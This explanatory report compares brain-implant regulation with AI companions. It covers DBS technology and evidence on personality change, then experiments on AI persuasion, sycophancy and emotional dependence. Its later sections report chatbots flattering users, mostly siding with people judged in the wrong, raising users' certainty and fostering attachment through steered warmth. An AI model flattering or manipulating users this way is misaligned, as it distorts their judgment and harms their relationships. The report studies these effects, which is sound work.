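# Brain implant regulation and AI that alters how users think

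## Brain implants, AI companions and the question of shared rules

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered generator sends electrical pulses through them, often for years. DBS is the best-known kind of neuromodulation, which means changing nervous system activity with a device. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. But the brain circuits for movement run beside those for emotion and motivation, and some patients report changes in mood, drive or sense of self. Regulators have rules for such implants that cover consent, the evidence a maker needs before sale and the reporting of harm afterwards. Some legislatures have recently added legal rights that protect the mind.

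AI companions are chatbots that maintain a personal relationship with a user across many conversations. Both companions and general assistants that remember their users, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can change users' beliefs, preferences and attachments, and the changes can outlast the conversation. Most of these systems are released as ordinary consumer products. Whether any of the implant rules would make sense for them depends a good deal on how the two technologies work and on which feature of an implant each rule is meant to address.

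### The parts of a stimulator

*Electrical Stimulation of Cells* describes how surgeons fit a DBS system. They use brain imaging to plan a route, make small holes in the skull and guide thin leads to the target. A wire under the skin connects the leads to the pulse generator, which usually sits in the chest. Each lead has several metal contacts near its tip. Some recent leads have 16, according to Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a report from a yearly meeting of clinicians, engineers and manufacturers.

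The target for deep brain stimulation (DBS) depends on the symptom. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons most often choose the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*). They may prefer part of the thalamus when tremor dominates, or the globus pallidus interna for patients prone to involuntary movements. Doctors consider DBS when medication fails to control the motor symptoms or causes intolerable side effects. Researchers still do not fully understand why the pulses help. One idea is that the pulses quiet the bodies of nearby nerve cells while exciting the fibres that lead away from them.

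The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews higher-risk medical devices for safety and effectiveness before companies may sell them, first authorised deep brain stimulation in 1997, for tremor. *A Reflection on Movement Disorders Fellowship Training in Deep Brain Stimulation* dates its later uses to 2002 for Parkinson's disease, 2003 for dystonia (a disorder of sustained muscle contractions), 2009 for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 2018 for epilepsy. Movement disorders still dominate practice. Among 601 patients at one German centre, *Impedance Problems and Their Causes* counted 337 with Parkinson's disease, 194 with tremor and 70 with dystonia. Treatment for depression remains experimental, and a multicentre trial is under way. This use bears most directly on AI because the treatment is intended to change mood, rather than doing so as a side effect.

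### How a clinician changes the effect

Unlike older brain surgery, which destroyed tissue, DBS lets a clinician adjust the treatment from outside the body. The clinician chooses which contact carries the current, which determines where in the brain it flows. The amplitude sets the strength of each pulse and how far the current spreads. Pulse width is the length of each pulse, and frequency is the number of pulses per second. Typical settings are an amplitude of a few volts or milliamps, a pulse width of 60 to 200 microseconds and a frequency of 60 to 130 pulses per second. At the common setting of 60 microseconds and 130 pulses per second, current flows less than 1% of the time.

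*The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* describes the standard procedure for finding good settings. The clinician activates one contact at a time, holds pulse width and frequency constant, and raises the amplitude in steps of half a volt or half a milliamp. At each step the clinician checks for a benefit, often by bending and straightening the patient's wrist, since stiffness usually responds within seconds. The clinician is looking for the lowest amplitude that helps and the lowest that causes unwanted effects. The gap between them is the therapeutic window, and a contact with a wide window gives the clinician a wider range of amplitudes to choose from. The wrist test would miss a change of temperament that builds up over weeks.

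Clinicians then keep adjusting the stimulation for months. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* describes a hospital that switched the stimulator on five to seven days after surgery. A rehabilitation centre then raised the amplitude gradually over several weeks while adjusting the patient's medication. The hospital retested the electrode contacts at three months and revised the settings again at six and twelve. Patients could usually alter the amplitude with a handheld device, but only within certain ranges. They can also turn the whole system off, and surgeons can remove it.

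### Stimulators that sense, and implants that mainly record

A traditional stimulator is open-loop, meaning it delivers the same pulses day and night, whatever the brain is doing. In an interview with Hannon (2026), in *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson’s*, Stanford neurologist Helen Bronte-Stewart compares this to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever measuring blood pressure. A closed-loop stimulator records brain signals through the implant and adjusts its output in response. Bronte-Stewart worked with the manufacturer Medtronic on a closed-loop system for Parkinson's disease, called adaptive DBS, which the FDA approved in February 2025.

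A month earlier, in January 2025, Medtronic (2025) had announced a CE mark for adaptive DBS in Europe. No central European agency approves devices of this kind. Instead, notified bodies, which national authorities designate and oversee, assess them against EU requirements, and the maker may then apply a CE mark and sell them. The Italian company Newronika (2026) announced a CE mark for its own adaptive system in July 2026. Closed-loop stimulation for epilepsy is older. The American company NeuroPace already sells a stimulator that responds to brain activity, and Fleeting and colleagues report on a study that enrolled 324 of the device's users after approval and followed them for three years. By late 2026, closed-loop stimulation is an approved therapy for a short list of conditions.

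A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain signals and turns them into commands or information, and many BCIs do nothing else. In the implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, flexible threads detect brain activity linked to intended movements, and software translates it into control of a computer. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the FDA has let the company begin a pivotal trial, the large study that normally supports an application for approval, after work with more than 30 participants. The implant is still investigational. China is further along. Its regulator cleared an implanted BCI from the company Neuracle for clinical use in March 2026, which Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes as a world first.

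The boundary between stimulators and BCIs is already blurring. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose single implant, from the German firm Cortec, both delivered therapeutic stimulation and let the patient control a computer. Medtronic (2025) promoted adaptive DBS as the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. Whether an implant is called a stimulator or a BCI is therefore a poor guide to whether it can alter a mind. A device that only records raises questions about who sees the data, but one that stimulates is the closer parallel to an AI companion because it raises the question of what it does to the person.

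### How a companion works

An AI companion is an app in which the user types or speaks and a large language model replies. The model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to calculate which words are likely to come next, and it builds its reply piece by piece. On its own, it retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so developers add stored memory. Software saves facts about the user (a sister's name, a bad week at work) or passages from old conversations, selects those that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model receives. The companion then appears to remember the user, although the model itself typically has not changed.

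A persona works in much the same way. The company, the user or both write instructions that give the model a name, a temperament and perhaps a role as friend or lover, and the model replies accordingly. Changing a few sentences in those instructions can make the character noticeably warmer or colder.

Training on user ratings goes deeper because it changes the model itself. Companies collect people's judgments of replies, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. In a common method, engineers use these judgments to train a second model to predict which replies people will like, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This makes the product more pleasant and often more useful. It also encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, because a flattering answer can get a better rating than a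 correct one.

The model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company can remotely replace it, rewrite the persona or change what the memory keeps. Users get the new version when they next open the app. Oversight falls largely to consumer protection agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which act against unfair or deceptive business practices, generally after a product is in use.

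In a loose sense, then, a companion is also a closed-loop device, because it adjusts to what the user says much as an adaptive stimulator adjusts to brain activity. The important difference is in their aims. A clinician sets up an adaptive stimulator to control a symptom, within limits chosen for one patient. A company decides what a companion's training rewards, and a large part of what it rewards is users' approval.

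### How many people use each

Fleeting and colleagues estimate that surgeons have placed at least 300,000 DBS devices, but one person can receive more than one. The closest figure for the number of people comes from a single manufacturer, Medtronic, whose *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS and BrainSense™ Electrode Identifier* gives 185,000 patients over more than 30 years.

ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is about 4,000 weekly users for every DBS device ever implanted. In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center data reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Neither figure counts companion use separately, and a clean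 count may not be possible, since a general assistant becomes a companion whenever someone treats it as one. Despite chatbots' wide use, more Americans say they hurt people who turn to them for social or mental health support than say they help, according to Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026).

### Where the two technologies differ

The obvious difference between brain implants and AI companions is that implants require surgery. A meta-analysis of 15,842 deep brain stimulation procedures, which *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* cites, put the infection rate at 5.0%. Deaths are rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* found that 0.27% of patients died in hospital after implantation between 2002 and 2019, and 0.05% in the last six of those years. A fair share of device regulation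 exists because of infections, broken wires and flat batteries, and those rules are of little use for regulating AI. But the need for surgery also limits who gets an implant. Nobody receives a stimulator without a diagnosis and a surgeon's agreement, and most patients have tried medication first. To use a chatbot, people only have to sign up. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

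A DBS patient also has a clinician who stays involved after the operation. The clinician knows what the patient was like before, sets the limits and can reverse a change that goes wrong. Clinicians can also do this from a distance. In a randomised trial that Fleeting and colleagues describe, patients whose clinicians reprogrammed the stimulator remotely improved about 15 days sooner than patients who came to the clinic. The user of an AI companion ordinarily has no such person. If the user's views or attachments drift, friends and family may be the only people who notice, and the company's logs may be the only record.

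No health system could assign a clinician to each of a billion users. At that scale, even a rare harm would affect many people. An effect that occurs in one user in 10,000 would harm about 30 people if 300,000 had implants, but 120,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. With so many users, a company that looked for small effects could also detect ones that no DBS study would ever have enough participants to find.

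Implants also change more slowly than chatbots, because regulators hold them close to the version they examined. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that until August 2026, patients in a trial of the Connexus BCI, from the American company Paradromics, needed FDA sign-off for each laptop or phone they wanted to connect. A chatbot company can replace its entire model in an afternoon. This difference is shrinking as implants become easier to update. Medtronic designed its current stimulator to take software upgrades, and one feature that helps clinicians choose a stimulation site arrived as an update to hardware already in use.

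The last difference, and the hardest to weigh, is that a stimulator acts on tissue while an AI companion acts through language. A user can doubt, answer or ignore what a companion says, but a patient cannot do the same with an electrical pulse. People also influence one another through language all the time without a licence. Users may therefore need less protection from AI companions than patients need from implants. But a companion's influence may also be harder to notice, because it comes in the same form as advice from a friend.

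Implant rules were developed for a product that a surgeon installs, a clinician adjusts and comparatively few people receive. Which of these rules protect the mind as well as the body, and could any of those work for an AI product that more than a billion people use, that its maker can change overnight and that acts only through words?

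## How brain stimulation can change mood, judgment and identity

Much of the debate over how brain implants affect the mind goes back to interviews with Parkinson's patients in the early 2000s. For *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), Schüpbach and colleagues examined 29 patients before surgeons placed electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, and again 18 to 24 months later. Movement improved markedly, quality of life rose, and cognitive tests showed no significant change, but the patients' social adjustment did not improve. Of 24 couples, 17 had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work. Nineteen of the 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, a finding that de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues highlight in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017).

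Schüpbach and colleagues followed only people who had the operation, so nobody can say how many of those marriages would have had the same outcome with the disease alone. It is also unclear what the 19 patients meant. "I don't feel like myself" could describe a low mood, or a body that suddenly works again after ten years of stiffness.

### Telling the changes apart

Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, argues that ethicists have made such changes harder to assess by treating several different ideas as one. Some reviewers group personality, identity, autonomy, agency, authenticity and self under the acronym PIAAAS, and some interviewers use several of the terms interchangeably. Pugh accepts the grouping for searching the literature and for interpreting patients, who can't be expected to use the terms as philosophers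 do. The distinctions still matter because a patient can lose one of these things and keep another.

For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed a man with Parkinson's who thought brain stimulation had restored him, except that he now had surges of feeling he could not stop. He called this "emotional incontinence" and found it embarrassing.

Judgment is the capacity to weigh facts and foresee consequences. A 54-year-old woman in the same study felt 15 years younger after her operation and was in an excellent mood, but she badly misjudged her strength. She ruptured a disc in her back trying to move a pool table and spent two months in a wheelchair.

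Wilt and colleagues take personality to mean a person's characteristic and fairly stable pattern of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire, so a bad week doesn't count as a change of personality. Brain stimulation may have changed the personality of Janet (a pseudonym), a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed. OCD causes intrusive thoughts and repetitive acts that people feel driven to perform. After stimulation, Janet spoke her mind more, lost friends over it and took less interest in other people.

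Narrative identity is the story a person tells to connect their past, present and expected future. Adrian, another participant, had developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for more than four decades. Minutes after his stimulation began, someone told him that he had changed completely, and he realised it was true. He came to call himself "Adrian-1" before stimulation and "Adrian-2" after it. Over the following years, he connected the two through a story in which Adrian-2 was the man he would have become without the illness. He pointed to habits he now shared with his father as evidence.

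Philosophers distinguish this from numerical identity, which concerns whether the same individual still exists. On Derek Parfit's psychological account, survival depends on direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting beliefs. Enough links hold from one day to the next if there are at least half as many as in nearly every actual person's life. Pugh thinks stimulation is highly unlikely to break enough links to fall below that threshold. Patients who say they have become a different person are almost always talking about their life story or their character.

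Authenticity concerns whether a change fits who the person is, and a patient may dislike a change but still recognise herself in it. One woman with OCD developed a sex drive so strong that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her and having the desires. She felt like herself again after her therapist changed the settings. Another woman sometimes found her new assertiveness excessive, but she considered it a part of herself that her compulsions had left no room for.

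Agency, in its narrow sense, is the ability to act. One woman said she hadn't changed as a person but noticed that she was somewhat less anxious. That was enough for her to go to her sister-in-law's birthday party, which she would once have avoided, though she still hated it.

A person is autonomous only if they can act and their actions follow from their own values. Pugh cites an elderly man who became aggressively hypersexual during stimulation. He could act, but on urges that, by his own account, he did not want and could not control. He still held the values that his behaviour violated, so he could recognise the problem. Pugh thinks it would be more serious if stimulation changed a patient's values, because the patient would then judge the treatment by the altered values. This is one reason consent becomes difficult when a patient's wishes change with the stimulation.

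### What patients report

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD, 6 to 91 months after surgery, and asked whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. Even those who were content often had to get used to their own reactions. Peter, who had been cut off from the world for twenty years, heard himself accept invitations and wondered whether that was really him.

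The figure of 13 out of 18 is not a reliable estimate for OCD patients in general. The researchers chose participants for variety, and therapists recommended some of them because they were articulate. The clinic also routinely combined stimulation with cognitive behavioural therapy. And people with OCD seek treatment because they want to think and feel differently, which gives them a reason to see a change as recovery.

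Parkinson's patients, who mainly want to move better, give more mixed accounts. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in Australia, and eight had felt estranged from themselves at least some of the time. The worst affected was a woman who developed mania and attempted suicide. Her children told her they did not recognise her, and she wished she could pull the device out. Gilbert and colleagues call this deteriorative estrangement, which involves a sense of having lost control. They also point to clinical trials in which implanted patients attempted or died by suicide.

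More of the patients experienced what Gilbert and colleagues call restorative estrangement. They felt they had recovered an earlier self, sometimes with more confidence than their abilities justified, as with the pool table. None of the four patients who had accepted Parkinson's as part of their lives felt estranged, compared with eight of the 13 who had found it intrusive. The researchers conclude that the people most alienated by their illness are the most likely to feel estranged after surgery. But they interviewed the patients at least a year after the operation, so the patients were describing their earlier attitude from memory, and someone unhappy with a new self may remember the old one differently.

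Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by starting their study, ELSA-DBS, before surgery. They gave 27 Parkinson's patients personality questionnaires and interviews, repeated them between three months and a year after the operation, and also questioned caregivers. Six patients (22%) and ten caregivers (43.5%) thought the patient's personality had changed. Caregivers described two patients as more selfish and one as behaving like a teenager, while some patients reported more laughter or a loss of motivation. The standard questionnaires did not adequately capture these changes.

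De Haan and colleagues suspect that the interviews also missed some changes, because they began with a yes-or-no question about whether personality had changed. Several of de Haan's own participants answered "no" to a similar question and then described enormous changes, which they saw as a return to themselves.

In the wider literature on Parkinson's, Wilt and colleagues found little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion or conscientiousness change after surgery. Patients fairly consistently reported progress towards their goals in work, social life and leisure. But most studies were too small to detect any but the strongest effects, and Wilt and colleagues found just one randomised trial. Newer publications have added little quantitative evidence. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 publications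 from a decade. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two contained quantitative data.

### Does stimulation threaten identity?

The philosopher Marya Schechtman, whose argument Pugh sets out, explains how an implant could threaten a person's narrative identity. A life story can include radical change, but the person telling it must be able to explain her actions, and the story must fit the facts. Suppose stimulation makes a cautious man reckless. He would be wrong to say that he thought things over and decided to live more boldly. He could correctly say that the electrodes caused the change, but he wouldn't be giving a reason of his own.

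Françoise Baylis, another philosopher, replies that the supposed threat to identity is false, misdirected or trivially true. It is false because identity is always changing, and there is no fixed true self for an implant to damage. It is misdirected because illness and its stigma harm a patient's identity more than the treatment does. If a threat means anything that disrupts a life story, the claim is true but trivial, since the disease would count as well. Baylis also thinks that Schechtman's reckless patient does have an explanation, because he chose the operation. Baylis makes an exception for cases such as pathological gambling, where stimulation may damage the patient's agency by leaving her unable to contribute meaningfully to the authorship of her own life.

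De Haan and colleagues object that accounts like these give clinicians little guidance. If patients can fit almost any change into a good enough story, nobody has grounds for calling a particular change a side effect and saying the settings should be adjusted. This objection seems right. The woman with the unwanted sex drive needed a change of settings, which she got, rather than a better story about it.

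Other critics question the evidence. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, whose paper Pugh discusses, argue that ethicists have built a large debate on little data and much speculation about how common the changes are and whether stimulation causes them. They still regard the changes as a critical ethical concern. The lecture *Deep brain stimulation enhances control and restores valued personality characteristics* draws on one laboratory's studies of patients with movement disorders and rejects the claim that stimulation causes a loss of control.

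The two sides may have different patients in mind. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* mentions people who describe their treatment as "a second birth", others who no longer feel like themselves, and many cases in which nobody notices any change. *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* (Bluhm and colleagues, 2019) argues that the philosophical debate frames the problem too narrowly, and that mania raises a different kind of concern from the ordinary difficulties of adjusting to treatment. If most patients regain control while a few lose it, an average would show only the gain. The general claim that stimulation threatens identity looks overstated, but the case for protecting the minority who come to serious harm doesn't depend on it, because a patient with mania needs help whichever theory of identity is correct.

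### What causes the changes

*Mood response to deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2012) provides some of the best evidence that the current itself affects mood. The 24 Parkinson's patients in the study reported a more positive mood and less anxiety and apathy with stimulation on either or both sides of the brain. Stimulation on the left improved mood more than stimulation on the right, and on the right the improvement was related to the position of the active electrode contact. If patients felt better only because they were relieved to move again, the improvement would hardly depend on that position.

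Individual cases are consistent with this. One woman whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed set out on foot to reach her husband, who was days away. She knew her clinicians had turned up the stimulation that day, and this comforted her because it meant they could fix the problem.

Slower changes are much harder to attribute to stimulation. Parkinson's disease itself affects the mind. Wilt and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 40% of patients have depression or anxiety and 17 to 70% have apathy. Medication also has an effect. Gilbert and colleagues report that almost 17% of patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate a chemical messenger the disease depletes, develop compulsive behaviour such as gambling or overeating. Doctors often reduce the medication when surgery goes well, and this can cause apathy. A patient who loses interest in things six months after an operation may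 therefore be reacting to the lower dose rather than to the stimulation.

Someone who suddenly recovers after years of illness has to work out what to do with their time, and a spouse who has been their carer has to find another role. Researchers call the difficulty of adjusting to being well the "burden of normality". It could cause marital conflict even if the current has no direct effect on personality.

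Hope and close attention from specialists may also help patients. De Haan and colleagues describe a trial of DBS for depression in which some patients received stimulation and others had the implant but no active current. After 16 weeks, three of 15 patients with stimulation and two of 14 without it had responded. Another depression trial did find a difference, so these results do not show that the treatment is useless, but without a comparison group, researchers could easily attribute too much of patients' improvement to the current.

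Turning the stimulator off is one way to test whether it caused a change in a patient, and in some case reports this ended an episode of mania. But a change that persists with the current off could still be caused by the implant, because months of stimulation may alter the connections between nerve cells. After one implanted patient died by suicide, it was argued in the resulting legal case that the changes after surgery were probably due to stimulation in "significant but unquantifiable measure". When effects build up over months, it may not be possible to be more precise about a single patient.

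### Why questionnaires, patients and relatives disagree

Witt and colleagues, whose theory de Haan and colleagues discuss, hold that people really change only when their core attitudes do. A core attitude supports many others, which change when it does. Their example is a loss of belief in God. Standard personality questionnaires are poor at detecting such a change. They measure traits such as sociability and conscientiousness, and a person who has lost her faith may score the same as before. They also give her no opportunity to mention her faith or explain why losing it matters.

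In the study by Lewis and colleagues, 21 patients reported a change in mood, which 12 considered positive and nine negative. An average can hide such changes because they can offset each other, leaving the group's mean score close to zero.

A questionnaire from before surgery is also an awkward baseline because it describes a person who is already ill. Someone like Adrian has no healthy adult self to compare with. Personality change is also hard to measure without an agreed definition of personality. Witt and colleagues admit that they lack clear criteria for which attitudes count as core, and *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of psychological and ethical research, reports that scholars still have no universally accepted definition of personality.

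Relatives often notice changes that patients miss. In a study by Pham and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues summarise, 40 Parkinson's patients answered personality questionnaires before and three months after surgery. Relatives reported that the patients had become worse at thinking before they acted, but the patients saw no such change. Stimulation may have impaired their self-awareness, much as alcohol does, so that the people most affected were the least able to report it. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about possible effects on personality and identity, which are particularly hard to manage when patients do not acknowledge that their mental state is causing them problems.

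Relatives have their own stake in how a patient changes, though. Adrian was delighted with his new self. His wife, who had met him long after his illness began, was glad that he suffered less but felt that this was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he annoyed people, and she became reluctant to go out with him. When the couple tried other stimulation settings, his compulsions came straight back. Pugh cites research suggesting that people tend to identify someone's true self with whatever they themselves consider good. A disagreement about whether this is the real Adrian may therefore be partly about how a husband should behave.

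### What a usable measure would need

A better measure would be based on what patients say they care about before the operation. Wilt and colleagues describe a method in which patients, and sometimes caregivers, name the values, goals or traits that matter most to them and then rate these over the course of treatment. This lets researchers compare patients numerically without deciding in advance what a good result looks like. Researchers have used it in only a few studies so far.

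The questions would have to separate things that patients easily confuse. "Have you changed as a person?" is a bad question, because one patient says "yes, totally" and another "not at all" when both mean that they have become who they really are. It would be better to ask separately about behaviour and outlook, and to ask both whether a change feels like the patient's own and whether it is welcome. Pugh adds that the wording should be neutral, since researchers in some early studies assumed that changes after treatment were a failure to adjust.

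Someone who knows the patient should answer as well. If the two accounts differ, a researcher should keep both, because averaging them would erase the warning sign that Pham and colleagues found. The record also needs dates for every change in settings and medication and for events such as a divorce or a new job. Without these dates, nobody could separate the causes. Researchers can do all this without a settled theory of the self. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a therapist mainly needs to learn whether the changes feel right to the patient and whether the patient and family disagree about them.

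Most of these methods don't require electrodes, so they could also be used to study AI companions. A company could ask new users what they value and ask again six months later. It could also randomly assign users to different versions of a companion and compare them, which would help show whether the companion caused any changes. Finding a second observer, such as a spouse, would be harder, because the company usually isn't in touch with one and many users would reasonably object if it tried to be. It is also too late to get a baseline for the hundreds of millions of people who have already talked to a companion, since a baseline has to come before the first conversation.

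## What experiments show about AI changing users' beliefs and attachments

Researchers deal with the missing baseline in two ways. Some recruit volunteers and question them before having them talk to a chatbot for a few minutes or a few weeks. Others recruit people who already use one and pay them to stop. In the best studies, researchers assign people to groups at random.

The experiments examine whether AI changes users' minds about political questions, makes them surer that they are right, changes how they spend their time, or leads them to grow attached to the chatbot. Any of these effects can happen without the others, so evidence for one is poor evidence for the rest.

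### Political and factual beliefs

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, opinion moved 8.3 percentage points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When they were told to focus on facts and evidence, the difference was 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, participants kept 36 to 42% of the original shift.

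In these experiments, giving the models details of a person's views and background added less than one point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear chatbots that use personal information to exploit each user's weaknesses. Special training and better instructions added more, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, yet the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did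 no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims, about 37 per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when slowed.

The same team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the statements. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Earlier follow-ups had stopped at one or two months. The two-month follow-up was by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. AI persuasion was beneficial in that case, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also cite work in which AI led people to adopt such beliefs.

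Changes in people's opinions also don't reliably predict changes in their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A company that only surveyed its users' opinions could miss a change in their behaviour.

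It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI companions. In most of these experiments, paid volunteers talked to an unfamiliar system instructed to persuade them. That instruction may not be essential, since *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted even without it. The effect of repeated conversations is a larger unknown. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of conversations over four weeks, notes that existing studies often measure only the immediate shift after a single exposure. Daily conversations with the same companion might renew each small effect before it fades, or the user might stop listening.

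### Confidence in one's own judgment

Sycophancy can make a user surer of an opinion without changing it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

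The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The researchers measured all of this straight after the chat, so it is unknown whether people actually apologised less.

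In Cheng and colleagues' study, the non-sycophantic model also brought up the other person's point of view more often, so the gap between the groups could reflect the benefit of being challenged as well as the harm of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by adding a neutral model that neither agreed nor disagreed. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had regular conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no AI for the study. People with the sycophantic model felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. They were also no less intellectually humble than the neutral group and no more inclined to rate themselves above average. Part of the effect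 that Cheng and colleagues found was therefore probably due to the non-sycophantic model challenging people.

A chatbot can also raise confidence without flattery, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. Suppose a user trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Because the chatbot chose these examples to match the guess, they would fit it even if the true rule were "any numbers that go up". A perfectly rational person who took them for independent evidence would become steadily more confident without getting closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) sets out this argument mathematically and tests it. Among 105 participants who received feedback from an ordinary GPT model, confidence in their own hypothesis rose by 5.4 points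 between the first and third rounds, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary).

### How people spend their time

The best evidence on the effects of time spent with chatbots comes from an experiment that restricted access to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, using a browser extension to block the main services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they were free to use AI again.

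This is surprising because few of these people were using ChatGPT for company, and 84% used it most often for work or other practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues, which suggests that a chatbot can displace small conversations that people don't usually think of as social. Mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

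Uneven dropout and self-selection weaken the study. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and people who badly needed their chatbot were unlikely to volunteer to give it up for $40 a week. Self-reports also need checking. In the follow-up, the two-week group said they were now using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

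Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, the group using a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

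Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because the users had less contact with people. But only 439 users answered the second survey. Users also chose how much to use the app, so something else, such as friends moving away, could have both lowered their wellbeing and led them to take up a companion.

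### Emotional dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's warmth almost as a clinician adjusts a stimulator. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as jokes, displays of emotion and claims to have had personal experiences, then added or subtracted it as the model replied. The model behaved as usual at 0, was warmest at +1 and coldest at −1. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

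People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in AI companionship in future. They also began to tire of the model. The warm versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. The researchers compare this with dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. These cases are trends in a few survey answers, not diagnoses.

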